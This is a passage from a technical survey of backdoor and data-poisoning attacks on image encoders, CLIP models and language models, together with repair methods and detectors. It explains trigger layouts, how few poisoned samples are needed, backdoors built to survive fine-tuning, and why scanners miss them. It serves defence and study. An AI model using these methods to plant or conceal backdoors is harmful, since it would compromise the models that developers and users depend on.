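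The attacker poisoned 1% of the pretraining data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for Tiny-ImageNet. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time on STL-10, 90% to 100% on a task that checks whether people wear face masks, and 40% to 50% on satellite images. Each rate comes from ten trials, so a ten-point difference means little. When the encoder was pretrained on all of ImageNet, the attack succeeded in seven of ten trials on the face-mask task. Like BadEncoder, the attack also depends on the accuracy of the downstream classifier. It succeeded every time for most STL-10 target classes, but only 11% of the time for "dog", because the classifier recognised just half of the real dogs. An attacker targeting three tasks needed to poison 1% of the data for each, and splitting 1% among the three lowered the success rate.

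CorruptEncoder applies the same idea to triggers. The attacker cuts out a target object, such as a Rottweiler, and pastes it onto an unrelated background together with the trigger. The aim is for one crop to show part of the dog without the trigger and the other to show the trigger without the dog. For a square crop of side s, let p₁(s) be the probability of the first event and p₂(s) that of the second. Zhang and colleagues choose the layout that maximises

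$$p = \frac{1}{S} \int_0^S p_1(s)\, p_2(s)\, ds$$

where S is the largest possible crop. They prove that the dog belongs in a corner, that the trigger belongs in the centre of the space the dog leaves free, and that in a side-by-side layout the background should be no taller than the dog. Numerical calculation adds that it should be about twice as wide, and in their experiments the success rate did peak at that width.

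With 650 poisoned pictures (0.5%) and three pictures of the target class, CorruptEncoder succeeded on 72% to 96% of triggered pictures across four downstream tasks. In the same tests, CTRL reached 18% to 35%, Saha and colleagues' attack 1% to 14%, and a version of PoisonedEncoder with a trigger 44% to 77%. Zhang and colleagues designed CorruptEncoder and ran the comparison themselves, but they gave CTRL and Saha and colleagues' attack 650 pictures of the target class, so the comparison was not biased against those two in that respect. One backdoor for "hunting dog" also worked about 90% of the time in each of three separate tasks that contained the class, so the downstream classifiers, all of them linear, inherited it almost completely.

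Turning off random cropping during pretraining cut CorruptEncoder's success rate from 90% to 2%, which supports the explanation, although it also nearly halved the encoder's ordinary accuracy. One result from Saha and colleagues seems to point the other way. They put the trigger in only one of the two views of a picture and left the other clean. If training simply tied whatever was in one view to whatever was in the other, this should have produced a strong backdoor. Instead, the number of pictures wrongly assigned to the target class, averaged over the ten target classes, fell from 461 to 52. They concluded that in the usual attack, the encoder learns to detect the trigger because both views contain it, and then treats it as part of the target class.

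The two accounts may be compatible. In Saha and colleagues' test, the view with the trigger usually showed the target object as well, so the encoder could match the views by the object without relying on the trigger. CorruptEncoder's layout often leaves the encoder a view without the object, and then the trigger is the main thing left to match. The explanation matters for anyone designing a pretraining method to resist these attacks, though the evidence that they work doesn't depend on it.

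### Does the number of poisoned examples count, or the fraction?

| Attack | Goal | Poisoned examples | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | One chosen picture | 3 pairs | 0.0001% |
| Carlini and Terzis | Backdoor | 300 pairs | 0.01% |
| Saha and colleagues | Backdoor | about 650 pictures | 0.5% |
| PoisonedEncoder | One chosen picture | 500 to 1,000 pictures | 1% |
| CTRL, on CIFAR-10 | Backdoor | 500 pictures | 1% |
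| CorruptEncoder | Backdoor | 650 pictures | 0.5% |

The backdoors without captions needed 50 to 100 times more poison than the one with captions as a share of the dataset, but about twice as much by number of examples. Which comparison is right depends on whether the required share or the required number stays fixed as the dataset grows. If an attacker needs 0.01% of the data, that is 40,000 pairs for CLIP's 400 million and 200,000 for a dataset of two billion, whereas a requirement of 300 pairs would be the same for both.

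In the largest test of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight, as is usual in practice, so larger models received proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each with an ordinary opening, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models, three for each combination of settings. A successful backdoor made the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

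The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the 13-billion-weight model had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For that model, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The backdoor also appeared at about the same point in training for every size, after the model had read a similar number of poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-weight model, using poisoned examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples mixed in.

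The backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether they survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor.

Carlini and Terzis asked the same question about pictures and captions four years earlier, on a smaller scale. They kept the number of poisoned pairs at 300 and varied the dataset from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. The share of poison fell from 0.6% to 0.01%, but the backdoor score barely changed. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score held up to 1 million pairs but dropped at 2 million and 3 million. They interpreted these results as evidence of a threshold number of poisoned pairs, above which more clean data does not dilute the poison. But the drop with 75 pairs means that the threshold depends somewhat on the dataset's size.

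Their targeted attacks fit less well with the idea that a constant number of poisoned pairs is enough. The attacks on 15 million pairs used five times as many poisoned pairs as those on 3 million and succeeded half as often. This is only weak evidence, because the two datasets have different pictures and captions and the gap is less than two standard errors. There is even less evidence for training on pictures alone, because most experiments kept the dataset the same size, so the number and share of poisoned pictures rose and fell together. Saha and colleagues moved from 100 ImageNet classes to all 1,000 and poisoned every Rottweiler picture, about 1,300 or 0.1% of the data. MoCo v2 then labelled about 2% of triggered pictures "Rottweiler", compared with 9% for 650 poisoned pictures among the 100 classes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the other triggered pictures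 were labelled as similar breeds such as the Dobermann, and the smaller set has fewer breeds to confuse.

The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the dataset because clean pictures don't contain the attacker's trigger, so adding more of them does nothing to contradict what the encoder learns about it. Larger datasets also usually go with larger networks, which seem easier to poison. In Carlini and Terzis's tests, an image encoder with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million did every time. If this pattern continues, ordinary pretraining will fall further short of the best possible defence as datasets grow. Under the Lethal Dose Conjecture, the number of poisoned examples that the best defence can tolerate is proportional to the size of the dataset, whereas 250 or 300 would be enough to backdoor an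 undefended model at every size.

Applying these results to an image–text encoder trained on billions of pairs means extrapolating in several ways that the experiments did not test. The line for 300 poisoned pairs is flat but ends at a dataset of 3 million pairs, and two billion is more than 600 times that. The weaker line for 75 pairs bends before the end. The language-model experiments cover far more data, but those models learn to predict the next token and have no second network that could absorb the change. Carlini and Terzis also trained on every poisoned pair 30 times, in batches of 1,024. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so a single poisoned pair would make up a much smaller part of an update, and a publisher with billions of pairs may train on each one fewer times.

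The picture-and-caption test also measured something narrower than success on a downstream task. A high backdoor score means that pictures with the trigger lie close to one another, but the score doesn't measure which class they lie near. For a zero-shot classifier, the poisoned captions presumably determine the class. A linear probe depends on where the class's own photographs lie, and in Zhang and colleagues' rerun, a caption attack with 500 poisoned pairs missed that region for three of five classes. The evidence on scale is therefore weakest for linear probes, where a certificate over the fine-tuning data would be used.

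## Experiments on removing the flaw: robust pretraining, fine-tuning and repair

In most of the experiments so far, the publisher trained the encoder on unfiltered scraped data, and the developer built a classifier on it without trying to remove any backdoor. A publisher can instead change the training so that a few poisoned pairs have less influence, and a developer can retrain or repair an encoder before using it. Researchers have tested both approaches by planting a backdoor, applying a remedy and measuring how often the trigger still works.

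### Changing how the encoder learns

Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, defend CLIP during pretraining with RoCLIP. The method relies on the model learning poisoned pairs more slowly than ordinary ones early in training. Thousands of ordinary pairs match photographs of dogs with captions about dogs, and their updates push the weights in the same direction. A poisoned pair, such as a photograph of a stop sign with the caption "speed limit", lacks this reinforcement, so the image's vector takes longer to approach the caption's.

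RoCLIP keeps a pool of recent captions, about 2% of the number of training pairs. On every third pass through the data, it matches each picture with the caption in the pool that has the nearest vector, instead of the picture's own caption. A picture of a dog still usually gets a caption about a dog, but the stop sign gets a caption about stop signs or an unrelated one, which keeps undoing the attacker's link. The other passes use the ordinary CLIP loss. On all passes, RoCLIP trains on randomly altered copies of the pictures and captions, for example with parts cropped away or words replaced.

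Yang and colleagues gave 16 pictures 50 misleading captions each in one training run on a million pairs. The model gave 15 of the 16 the attacker's label after ordinary training and two after RoCLIP. A backdoor planted with 150 pairs worked on 78% of 300 test pictures after ordinary training and on none after RoCLIP. When poison made up 1% of the data, Yang and colleagues swapped the captions on every second pass, and the targeted attack succeeded 12.5% of the time, against 100% without the defence. They report that the defence also held when they mislabelled pictures as similar classes, such as a dog as a cat, which should make the swapped captions less helpful.

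Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe the zero-shot accuracy as similar to CLIP's. Linear probes improved on nine of ten datasets. The random alterations account for much of both that gain and the defence. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, the alterations alone cut the backdoor's success rate from 42% to 0.3%. Adding the caption pool stopped the remaining attacks but lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 from 72.9% to 67.1%.

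Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, pretrained CLIP models on three million picture-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned to make the models associate a small square with "banana". When they added a second loss that matches each picture with an altered copy of itself, the backdoor still worked on 91% of triggered pictures. One likely reason this pretraining did worse than RoCLIP is that it still matched captions with unaltered pictures, so the square was present every time the model saw the poisoned caption, whereas RoCLIP's random crops sometimes cut it out.

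Bansal and colleagues also tried a method that looks for poisoned pairs during pretraining and makes the model unlearn them. It found 65% of the pairs with the square, but the backdoor still worked on 99.9% of triggered pictures. The method had missed about 530 poisoned pairs, and 75 were enough for a 95% success rate in the same series of experiments. When the attacker put the trigger only on pictures whose captions already mentioned bananas, the method found three of the 1,500 poisoned pairs.

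That figure of 75 is lower than Carlini and Terzis's results would suggest, since their backdoor worked about half the time with 300 pairs in a dataset of the same size. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 passes instead of 30 and in batches of 128 pairs instead of 1,024. Both choices give each poisoned pair more influence, which is consistent with the lower figure, although a single target class is too little for a firm comparison.

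### What ordinary fine-tuning does

RoCLIP is no use to a developer who downloads a finished encoder. Training a linear probe does not help either, since it leaves the encoder's weights, and any flaw in them, unchanged. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, point out that many users have no alternative, because their devices lack the memory to compute updates for a whole encoder. (They are a third group, separate from the makers of INACTIVE and of CorruptEncoder.)

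Developers with more computing power can retrain the encoder itself, but the result depends on the kind of training. Bansal and colleagues continued training their poisoned models with the ordinary CLIP loss on 100,000 clean pairs. The square still worked on 99.8% of the pictures containing it, because clean pairs don't train the model to ignore it.

Training with labels worked far better. Bansal and colleagues retrained the whole image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures, 50 for each class, and the attack's success rate fell to zero for three kinds of trigger and to 0.17% for a fourth. With only 5,000 labelled pictures, the attack's success rate with the square trigger was again zero, but the classifier labelled only 12% of clean pictures correctly, less than the 19% the model had achieved as a zero-shot classifier. The developer therefore needs a fair amount of labelled data for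 this remedy to be worthwhile. Poison-then-Hide was designed to defeat this remedy with a backdoor that fine-tuning revives.

### Separating pictures from words

CleanCLIP, the remedy that Bansal and colleagues propose, needs no labels. A backdoor planted through captions is a link between something in pictures and something in text, so they add training that concerns pictures alone and text alone. The loss is

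$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \frac{\lambda_2}{2}\left(L_{\text{img}} + L_{\text{txt}}\right)$$

Here L_img is a contrastive loss much like SimCLR's, which matches each picture with an altered copy of itself. L_txt does the same for captions, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The new terms make the encoder represent a picture by what it shares with its altered copies, while the CLIP loss keeps pictures and captions aligned.

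The new terms weaken the backdoor, and the other part helps preserve accuracy. With the new terms alone, the square's success rate fell to 0.9%, but zero-shot accuracy dropped from 19% to 13%. With both parts, the success rate was 10.5% and accuracy was 18.1%. In a model trained on clean data, the vectors of a picture and its triggered copy had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Poisoning lowered this to about 0.2, and CleanCLIP raised it to about 0.7, as intended.

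A success rate of 10% is a large improvement on 99.9%, but it is still about 100 times what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. How much of the backdoor remains also depends on conditions that the developer may not control:

- With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the square still worked 53% of the time. Faint patterns spread over the whole picture were much easier to remove.
- When the clean pairs came from another collection of captioned photographs, MSCOCO, the square's success rate was 29%, and with a third collection it was 2.5%. In both cases zero-shot accuracy fell by about four points.
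- With 1,500 poisoned pairs in a pretraining set of 500,000, the success rate after CleanCLIP was 25%, against 8% when the set held three million.

The last result bears on whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded about 99% of the time at every dataset size, which fits the idea that the number matters. After the repair, more of the backdoor remained when the share of poison was larger. If this pattern holds at greater scale, models trained on larger datasets would be no harder to poison but somewhat easier to repair.

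Bansal and colleagues also applied CleanCLIP to a stronger model, OpenAI's released CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, then cut the attack's success rate from 94.6% to 17%.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues, 2025) introduces EftCLIP, which tries to choose better clean pairs for fine-tuning. The poisoned CLIP model lists the objects in a picture, and a segmentation model outlines those it can find. If CLIP ranks "umbrella" first but the segmentation model finds no umbrella, the picture is flagged as possibly containing a trigger. EftCLIP gives the classes of the other objects in flagged pictures more weight in the clean data, then fine-tunes as CleanCLIP does. On OpenAI's CLIP,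 the attack's success rate fell to 13.9%, compared with 17% for CleanCLIP, and accuracy was about a point higher.

The gain is modest, and the method makes strong assumptions. Hossain and colleagues say their method needs less data than CleanCLIP, but in these comparisons they fine-tuned on the same 100,000 or 250,000 pairs. They found the trigger in 87% to 90% of test pictures, but every one of those pictures carried it, so the test gives no false alarm rate. A developer with only ordinary pictures would have no triggers to find.

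### Copying the good parts into a new network

An encoder trained only on images has no text encoder, so CleanCLIP does not apply in full. Han, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders*, leave the suspect encoder unchanged and train a new one, starting from random weights, to imitate it on a small set of clean images. Since clean images never set off the backdoor, one might expect the new encoder to be clean.

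Training a new network to copy a poisoned encoder does not automatically remove the backdoor, even if the new network's training data never contains the trigger. When Han and colleagues trained the copy only to reproduce the old encoder's vectors and to match altered views of the same picture, the trigger still worked 69% of the time. Their method, MIMIC, adds a third training term that compares where in the picture each layer responds most strongly. The weight given to each layer depends on the mutual information between its output and the final feature vector, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

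Han and colleagues prove that this information can only grow from one layer to the next, and conclude that the harmless knowledge lies mostly in the last layer. The theorem holds for any layered network and any input, including triggered ones, so it is not enough by itself to distinguish harmless knowledge from a backdoor. The evidence for that distinction comes from measurements on a poisoned encoder, where the information was high in the late layers for clean pictures and negligible in every layer for triggered ones.

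The tests used small encoders, pretrained on CIFAR-10 or STL-10, and 2,000 clean pictures, about 4% of the pretraining data. MIMIC lowered BadEncoder's average success rate from 97.7% to 8.1% without loss of accuracy, and did better than seven existing defences. Plain fine-tuning on the same 2,000 pictures left a success rate of 17.5% and lowered accuracy by eight points. On house numbers, MIMIC left a success rate of 12% to 18%, but some of this was not due to the backdoor, since a trigger can produce similar rates in a clean encoder, as the figures from Jia and colleagues also show.

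Han and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the defence and trains the encoder so that the measured information is similar for clean and triggered pictures. This weakened the attack, which succeeded only 33% of the time before repair and 12% after. MIMIC also worked when a quarter of the supposedly clean pictures were poisoned. Applied to a clean encoder, it lowered accuracy by one point on one task and three on another, and raised it on house numbers. A developer who does not know whether an encoder is poisoned can therefore apply it with little risk. For CLIP, 4% of the pretraining data would be 16 million pairs, and the experiments leave open whether the amount needed grows with the dataset.

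### When the fine-tuning data is suspect as well

CleanCLIP and MIMIC both need clean data. Zhang and colleagues consider a user who has only a downloaded encoder and a labelled dataset, either of which may be poisoned. They first tested earlier defences in this setting, where the user trains only the last few layers, and found that the defences depended on training the whole network.

Methods that look for poisoned examples rely on those examples standing apart from clean ones in the network's features. When Zhang and colleagues trained a whole network on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the two groups did separate, but when they trained only the last layers, the groups overlapped. A simple patch attack succeeded 92% of the time without a defence and between 59% and 92% of the time with each of six detection methods. Another defence treats the examples that a network learns fastest as poisoned.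 On traffic signs it flagged 392 pictures, none of them poisoned, and unlearning them cut accuracy from 78% to 47%. A third approach prunes the channels (groups of neurons that respond to one feature) whose weights leave most room for a trigger to act. In encoders with planted backdoors, this often removed the wrong channels, and accuracy fell along with the attack's success rate.

Their own method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping or T-Core, looks for what is clean instead. It has four steps:

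1. From each class, it picks the 1% of pictures that belong to the largest cluster in every layer and keep the same neighbours from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 tests, every picture it picked was clean.
2. It trains the last layers to fit the whole dataset while giving wrong answers on the trusted pictures. The pictures that the network then gets most wrong are almost all clean, and they join the trusted set.
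3. It deliberately damages the encoder's performance by changing a few scaling weights, then finds which channels help most to restore it on the trusted set. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest to random values.
4. It trains the reset channels and the classifier on the trusted set, which grows to 90% of the data as training goes on.

Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks on encoders, including BadEncoder, CTRL and CorruptEncoder, and seven on labelled data. With T-Core, attack success rates were below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the encoder, the dataset, or both with the same trigger. Accuracy usually rose because the reset channels learned the user's task, but it often fell on STL-10, which has few training images. The method assumes that poisoned images are a minority within each class.

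The table compares the main results. The accuracy figures in the first seven rows are for ImageNet, and all are zero-shot except the 40.9%, which comes from a classifier trained on labels. The last four rows are averages over six combinations of encoder and task.

| Method | Clean data needed | Attack tested | Success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP (pretraining) | None | 16 chosen pictures, 50 captions each | 93.8%, 12.5% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
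| RoCLIP (pretraining) | None | Patch, 150 pairs | 78%, 0% | 9.6%, 6.6% |
| Fine-tuning, CLIP loss | 100,000 pairs | Patch, 1,500 pairs | 99.9%, 99.8% | 19.1%, 18.5% |
| Fine-tuning, labels | 50,000 labelled pictures | Patch, 1,500 pairs | 99.9%, 0% | 19.1%, 40.9% |
| CleanCLIP | 100,000 pairs | Patch, 1,500 pairs | 99.9%, 10.5% | 19.1%, 18.1% |
| CleanCLIP, OpenAI's model | 250,000 pairs | Patch, 1,500 pairs | 94.6%, 17.0% | 58.4%, 57.0% |
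| EftCLIP, OpenAI's model | 250,000 pairs | Patch, 1,500 pairs | 94.6%, 13.9% | 58.4%, 58.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 2,000 pictures | BadEncoder | 97.7%, 17.5% | 76.3%, 68.2% |
| MIMIC | 2,000 pictures | BadEncoder | 97.7%, 8.1% | 76.3%, 76.8% |
| MIMIC | 2,000 pictures | Saha and colleagues' attack | 50.7%, 9.8% | 72.9%, 74.5% |
| T-Core, encoder repair only | A fifth of the user's own data | BadEncoder | 98.8%, 2.1% | 71.5%, 83.4% |

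### An attack designed to last

Most of the attacks in these tests were not designed to survive repair, but the one in *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) was. Its trigger looks like a small QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attacker inserts a phrase about the target class into a picture's real caption and leaves the rest of the caption unchanged, so a filter is less likely to flag the pair as mismatched.

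The attack is also designed to survive fine-tuning, which tends to pull the vectors of triggered pictures back towards those of the pictures they resemble. It packs the triggered pictures' vectors into a tight cluster close to the target class, and steers the encoder's weights into a flat region, where small changes barely affect the loss. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so it should leave the backdoor in place.

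Liang and colleagues report a 99.99% attack success rate with 0.3% of the data poisoned. The rate stayed above 99.90% under nineteen defences, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 0.8%. In physical tests the trigger worked 65% of the time. The paper also gives a theoretical argument, summarised as a proof that the upper bound on the attack's success does not increase during clean fine-tuning. As summarised, the proof does not guarantee that the attack persists, because that would require a lower bound, so the evidence for persistence comes from the measurements.

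Liang and colleagues also assume a powerful attacker, with full control over the pretraining data, the training or both. For CLIP, 0.3% of the pretraining data would be 1.2 million pairs, about the quantity that Carlini and Terzis considered unrealistic to plant. A more likely attacker is someone who fine-tunes a public encoder on a smaller dataset and republishes it. They can use every part of the method, including the control over the weights.

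### What a low success rate is worth

The researchers could compute all these success rates because they had planted the triggers themselves. A developer with a downloaded encoder doesn't know the trigger, if there is one, and so cannot check whether a repair worked. The developer has to rely on results from other people's encoders, which are informative only to the extent that the real attacker resembles the one in the experiment. Those results are decent evidence that a repair works against someone who used BadEncoder and expected no repair, but poor evidence that it works against someone who has read about CleanCLIP.

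Even a result of zero has limits. If a trigger fails on all 300 test pictures, as it did after RoCLIP, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence), and this applies to that trigger on that encoder. To extend the stop-sign certificate to pictures with stickers, the developer would need to know that

$$h(g^*(x \oplus t)) = h(g^*(x)) \quad \text{for every trigger } t \text{ in a stated set}$$

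where g\* is the repaired encoder and h the classifier. An experiment checks the equation for the triggers that somebody tried. None of the repairs limits how far an untried trigger can move the vector, so the tests cannot supply the words "for every", however many of them succeed. They remain useful for choosing between remedies, and a developer who can afford full fine-tuning on labelled data has good reason to prefer it to a linear probe.

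Repair can also invalidate the developer's existing certificate. If the clean data for the repair comes from elsewhere, the proof still holds, but it assumes that this data is fixed, as it does for the encoder. T-Core, however, repairs the encoder with the fine-tuning data. One changed example could then alter g\* and therefore all 100 votes, so the vote-counting argument would guarantee nothing about changes to the fine-tuning data, just as it guarantees nothing about changes to the pretraining data.

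The theorem allows each voter to carry out its own repair using only its part of the data. But with 100 voters, the German traffic-sign dataset gives each one about 390 pictures, or nine per class. T-Core begins by picking the most typical 1% of every class, which would be less than one picture.

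## Can a poisoned encoder be recognised? Tests and proofs

Repairing an encoder takes clean data and computing time and sometimes reduces its accuracy, so a developer would like to know first whether it contains a backdoor. A reliable test would also support the clean-backbone assumption, which the certificate relies on but gives no way to check. Some tests examine the whole model before anyone uses it, and others examine each picture as it arrives. Cryptographers have also proved limits on what any test can find, and those limits depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor.

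### Scanning the finished classifier

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner for classifiers, searches for the smallest patch that makes a classifier assign any picture to a given class, and repeats this for every class. If a classifier has a backdoor for "speed limit", a small patch should be enough for that class, while the other classes need larger ones. The anomaly index measures how far the smallest patch stands out, and a value above 2 suggests a backdoor. Jia and colleagues ran the scanner on three classifiers built on their altered CIFAR-10 encoder. The index was 1.94 for traffic signs, 1.34 for house numbers and 1.25 for STL-10. All three classifiers therefore passed as clean, although the trigger worked on more than 98% of pictures in each task. One possible reason is that the trigger was not especially small, since it covered about a tenth of the picture.

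Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, ran a similar test on a CIFAR-10 encoder whose backdoor targeted one class of house numbers. The house-number classifier scored 2.18, just above the threshold. Classifiers for traffic signs and STL-10, built on the same encoder, scored 1.49 and 1.23. Those tasks don't contain the attacker's class, so the scanner had no obvious target. Scanning one classifier may therefore reveal little about the encoder. The scanner also cannot be used for zero-shot classification, which has no trained classifier on top of the encoder.

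MNTD, another detector, learns from examples of clean and backdoored models. Jia and colleagues trained 200 classifiers of each kind, trained 50 detectors on them, and tested the detectors on 20 new classifiers for STL-10, half of them built on an altered encoder. Every detector was right exactly half the time, as it would be if it labelled all 20 the same way. Jia and colleagues suspect that MNTD failed because nobody had tampered with the training of these classifiers. When they applied the method to encoders, accuracy on six test encoders averaged 52%.

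They acknowledge that more examples might help, since the original MNTD work used up to 2,048 models of each kind. But Feng and colleagues say it takes 48 hours to create one backdoored encoder by contrastive learning. At that rate, 4,096 encoders would take about 22 years on one machine.

### Searching for a trigger without labels

Feng and colleagues' own method, DECREE, scans the encoder directly and needs no classes. It looks for a side effect of attacks such as BadEncoder, which give all pictures with the trigger nearly the same vector. In one test with 1,024 CIFAR-10 pictures, adding the trigger raised the average similarity between pictures from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one.

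The tester doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE searches for one. It adjusts a pattern t and a mask a, whose values between 0 and 1 set how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, to solve

$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \|a\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q} \mathrm{sim}\big(g(x'_p),\, g(x'_q)\big) > \beta, \qquad x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

where g is the encoder, the sum runs over all pairs in a batch of N pictures, and β is a similarity close to 1. The search thus finds the smallest patch that collapses all the pictures onto one point. On a clean encoder this should take a large patch, so a small one is evidence of a backdoor. In a reimplementation by Jin and colleagues, the threshold was a tenth of the picture.

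The tester needs the encoder's weights and a modest set of clean pictures. Feng and colleagues report consistently high detection accuracy on 444 encoders, including some based on CLIP, even without access to the pretraining data. They included backdoors that tie the trigger to a caption, but they assume a fixed trigger that works on pictures of every class other than the target.

DECREE fails on Jin and colleagues' hidden backdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. It flagged none of five such models before the developer's fine-tuning and none of five afterwards. It also flagged none of ten clean models, so it did not distinguish them from the poisoned ones. Neural Cleanse flagged one of the five fine-tuned models, but the attacker's class was not among the five classes that it ranked most suspicious. Because these samples are small, a method that misses all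 five models could still have a true detection rate as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

### CLIP-Inspector

CLIP-Inspector, which did catch Jin and colleagues' backdoor in CLIP models, comes from work on a different threat. It covers a form of prompt tuning that adapts CLIP without changing either encoder. A small extra network reads each picture and produces part of the text encoder's input, in place of a fixed sentence such as "A photo of a stop sign". Companies may pay a provider to do this tuning, and a dishonest one can plant a backdoor in the small network. Both encoders stay clean, so a scan of them would find nothing.

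Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, give the tester the model's weights, a list of possible target classes and 1,000 unlabelled pictures that belong to none of them. For each class c, the method looks for a faint pattern δ that pushes these unrelated pictures into the class:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 4/255}\ \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x \in U}\Big[s_c(x+\delta) - \max_{c' \neq c} s_{c'}(x+\delta)\Big]$$

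Here U is the set of pictures, s_c is the model's score for class c, and the limit keeps every colour value within 4 steps of the original on a scale of 255. A backdoored class should stand out because the search makes fast progress and the resulting pattern also works on other pictures. The method combines these signs into one detection score per class and flags the model if the highest is at least two standard deviations above the average for all classes.

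CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of 50 models correctly. The experiment used ten datasets and four attacks plus clean models, which suggests 40 backdoored models and ten clean ones. If so, calling every model backdoored would have been right 80% of the time. A better measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. CLIP-Inspector's AUROC was 0.973, while Neural Cleanse's was 0.495, no better than chance.

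The threshold of two standard deviations above the average is a weak point. If clean models' scores for 50 classes were normally distributed, the highest score would exceed the threshold in about two models out of three, causing a false alarm. Jindal and colleagues suggest setting the threshold from models already known to be clean or backdoored, if the tester has any.

They also report that the method detects backdoors planted in the encoder itself. Jin and colleagues had to adapt it to their setting, and they ran it only on poisoned CLIP models, so there is no false-alarm rate. Their result is also hard to compare with DECREE's failure, which was on a different kind of network. Like Neural Cleanse, CLIP-Inspector needs a list of classes that includes the attacker's, so it is better suited to a developer who knows the task than to a publisher whose encoder may serve thousands of tasks.

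### Checking each picture

A developer can also look for pictures that set off a backdoor without first deciding whether the encoder is poisoned. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) uses a decoder, a network trained on clean pictures to rebuild a picture from its feature vector. If a yellow square has moved a stop sign's vector to the speed-limit region, the rebuilt picture should look unlike the one from the camera, and the method flags pictures where the difference is large. The developer doesn't need to know what the trigger is or how the attacker planted it.

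Two other groups later found that DeDe raised far too many false alarms. On Jin and colleagues' hidden backdoor, it cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 18% on an ImageNet network and from 53% to 7% on CLIP, but it also rejected 79% and 89% of clean pictures. The attack still succeeded on 96% and 66% of the triggered pictures that DeDe let through. These figures imply that it let through about 19% and 11% of triggered pictures, compared with 21% and 11% of clean ones, so it was rejecting pictures nearly at random.

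The other group, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), found in *The Platonic Defense* that DeDe separated clean from triggered pictures fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.78 over seven attacks, but that using it as a filter cut accuracy on clean pictures from about 76% to 30%. Both groups were presenting their own work, the first an attack and the second a rival defence.

Chen and colleagues' defence relies on the observation that large encoders trained separately, by different methods, come to agree about which pictures resemble one another. If a suspect encoder places a picture among speed-limit signs while two trusted encoders place it among stop signs, something is probably wrong. The defence trains a network to compute an "energy", a number that is low when the suspect encoder's vector for a picture fits the trusted encoders' vectors for it and high when it does not. The network is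 trained only on clean pictures, using true matches, in which all the vectors come from one picture, and false matches, in which the suspect encoder's vector comes from a different picture than the trusted vectors.

A second version of the network repairs the suspect vector by moving it towards one that the trusted encoders support. The developer needs only the suspect encoder's output, not its weights. In the main tests, the trusted encoders were DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP.

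Across seven attacks on encoders trained only on images, including BadEncoder, CTRL and CorruptEncoder, the repair cut the average success rate from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Noisy Alignment had the highest success rate after the repair, at 18%. As a detector, the method had an AUROC of 0.94 on these seven attacks and 0.95 on two attacks on CLIP. Two older detectors each did well on only one group. Beatrix scored 0.97 on the seven attacks and 0.59 on the CLIP attacks, while DetectCLIP scored 0.31 and 1.00.

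Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the ideal energy function:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{false match}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{true match}}[E] \ \geq\ I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's vectors Z_s and the trusted ones Z_r, so more agreement between the encoders means a wider gap. But a false match in this theorem pairs vectors from pictures chosen at random, whereas an attacker chooses the target for a triggered picture. If that target resembles the true class, such as a speed limit of 50 instead of 30, the mismatch may be much smaller than the average, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

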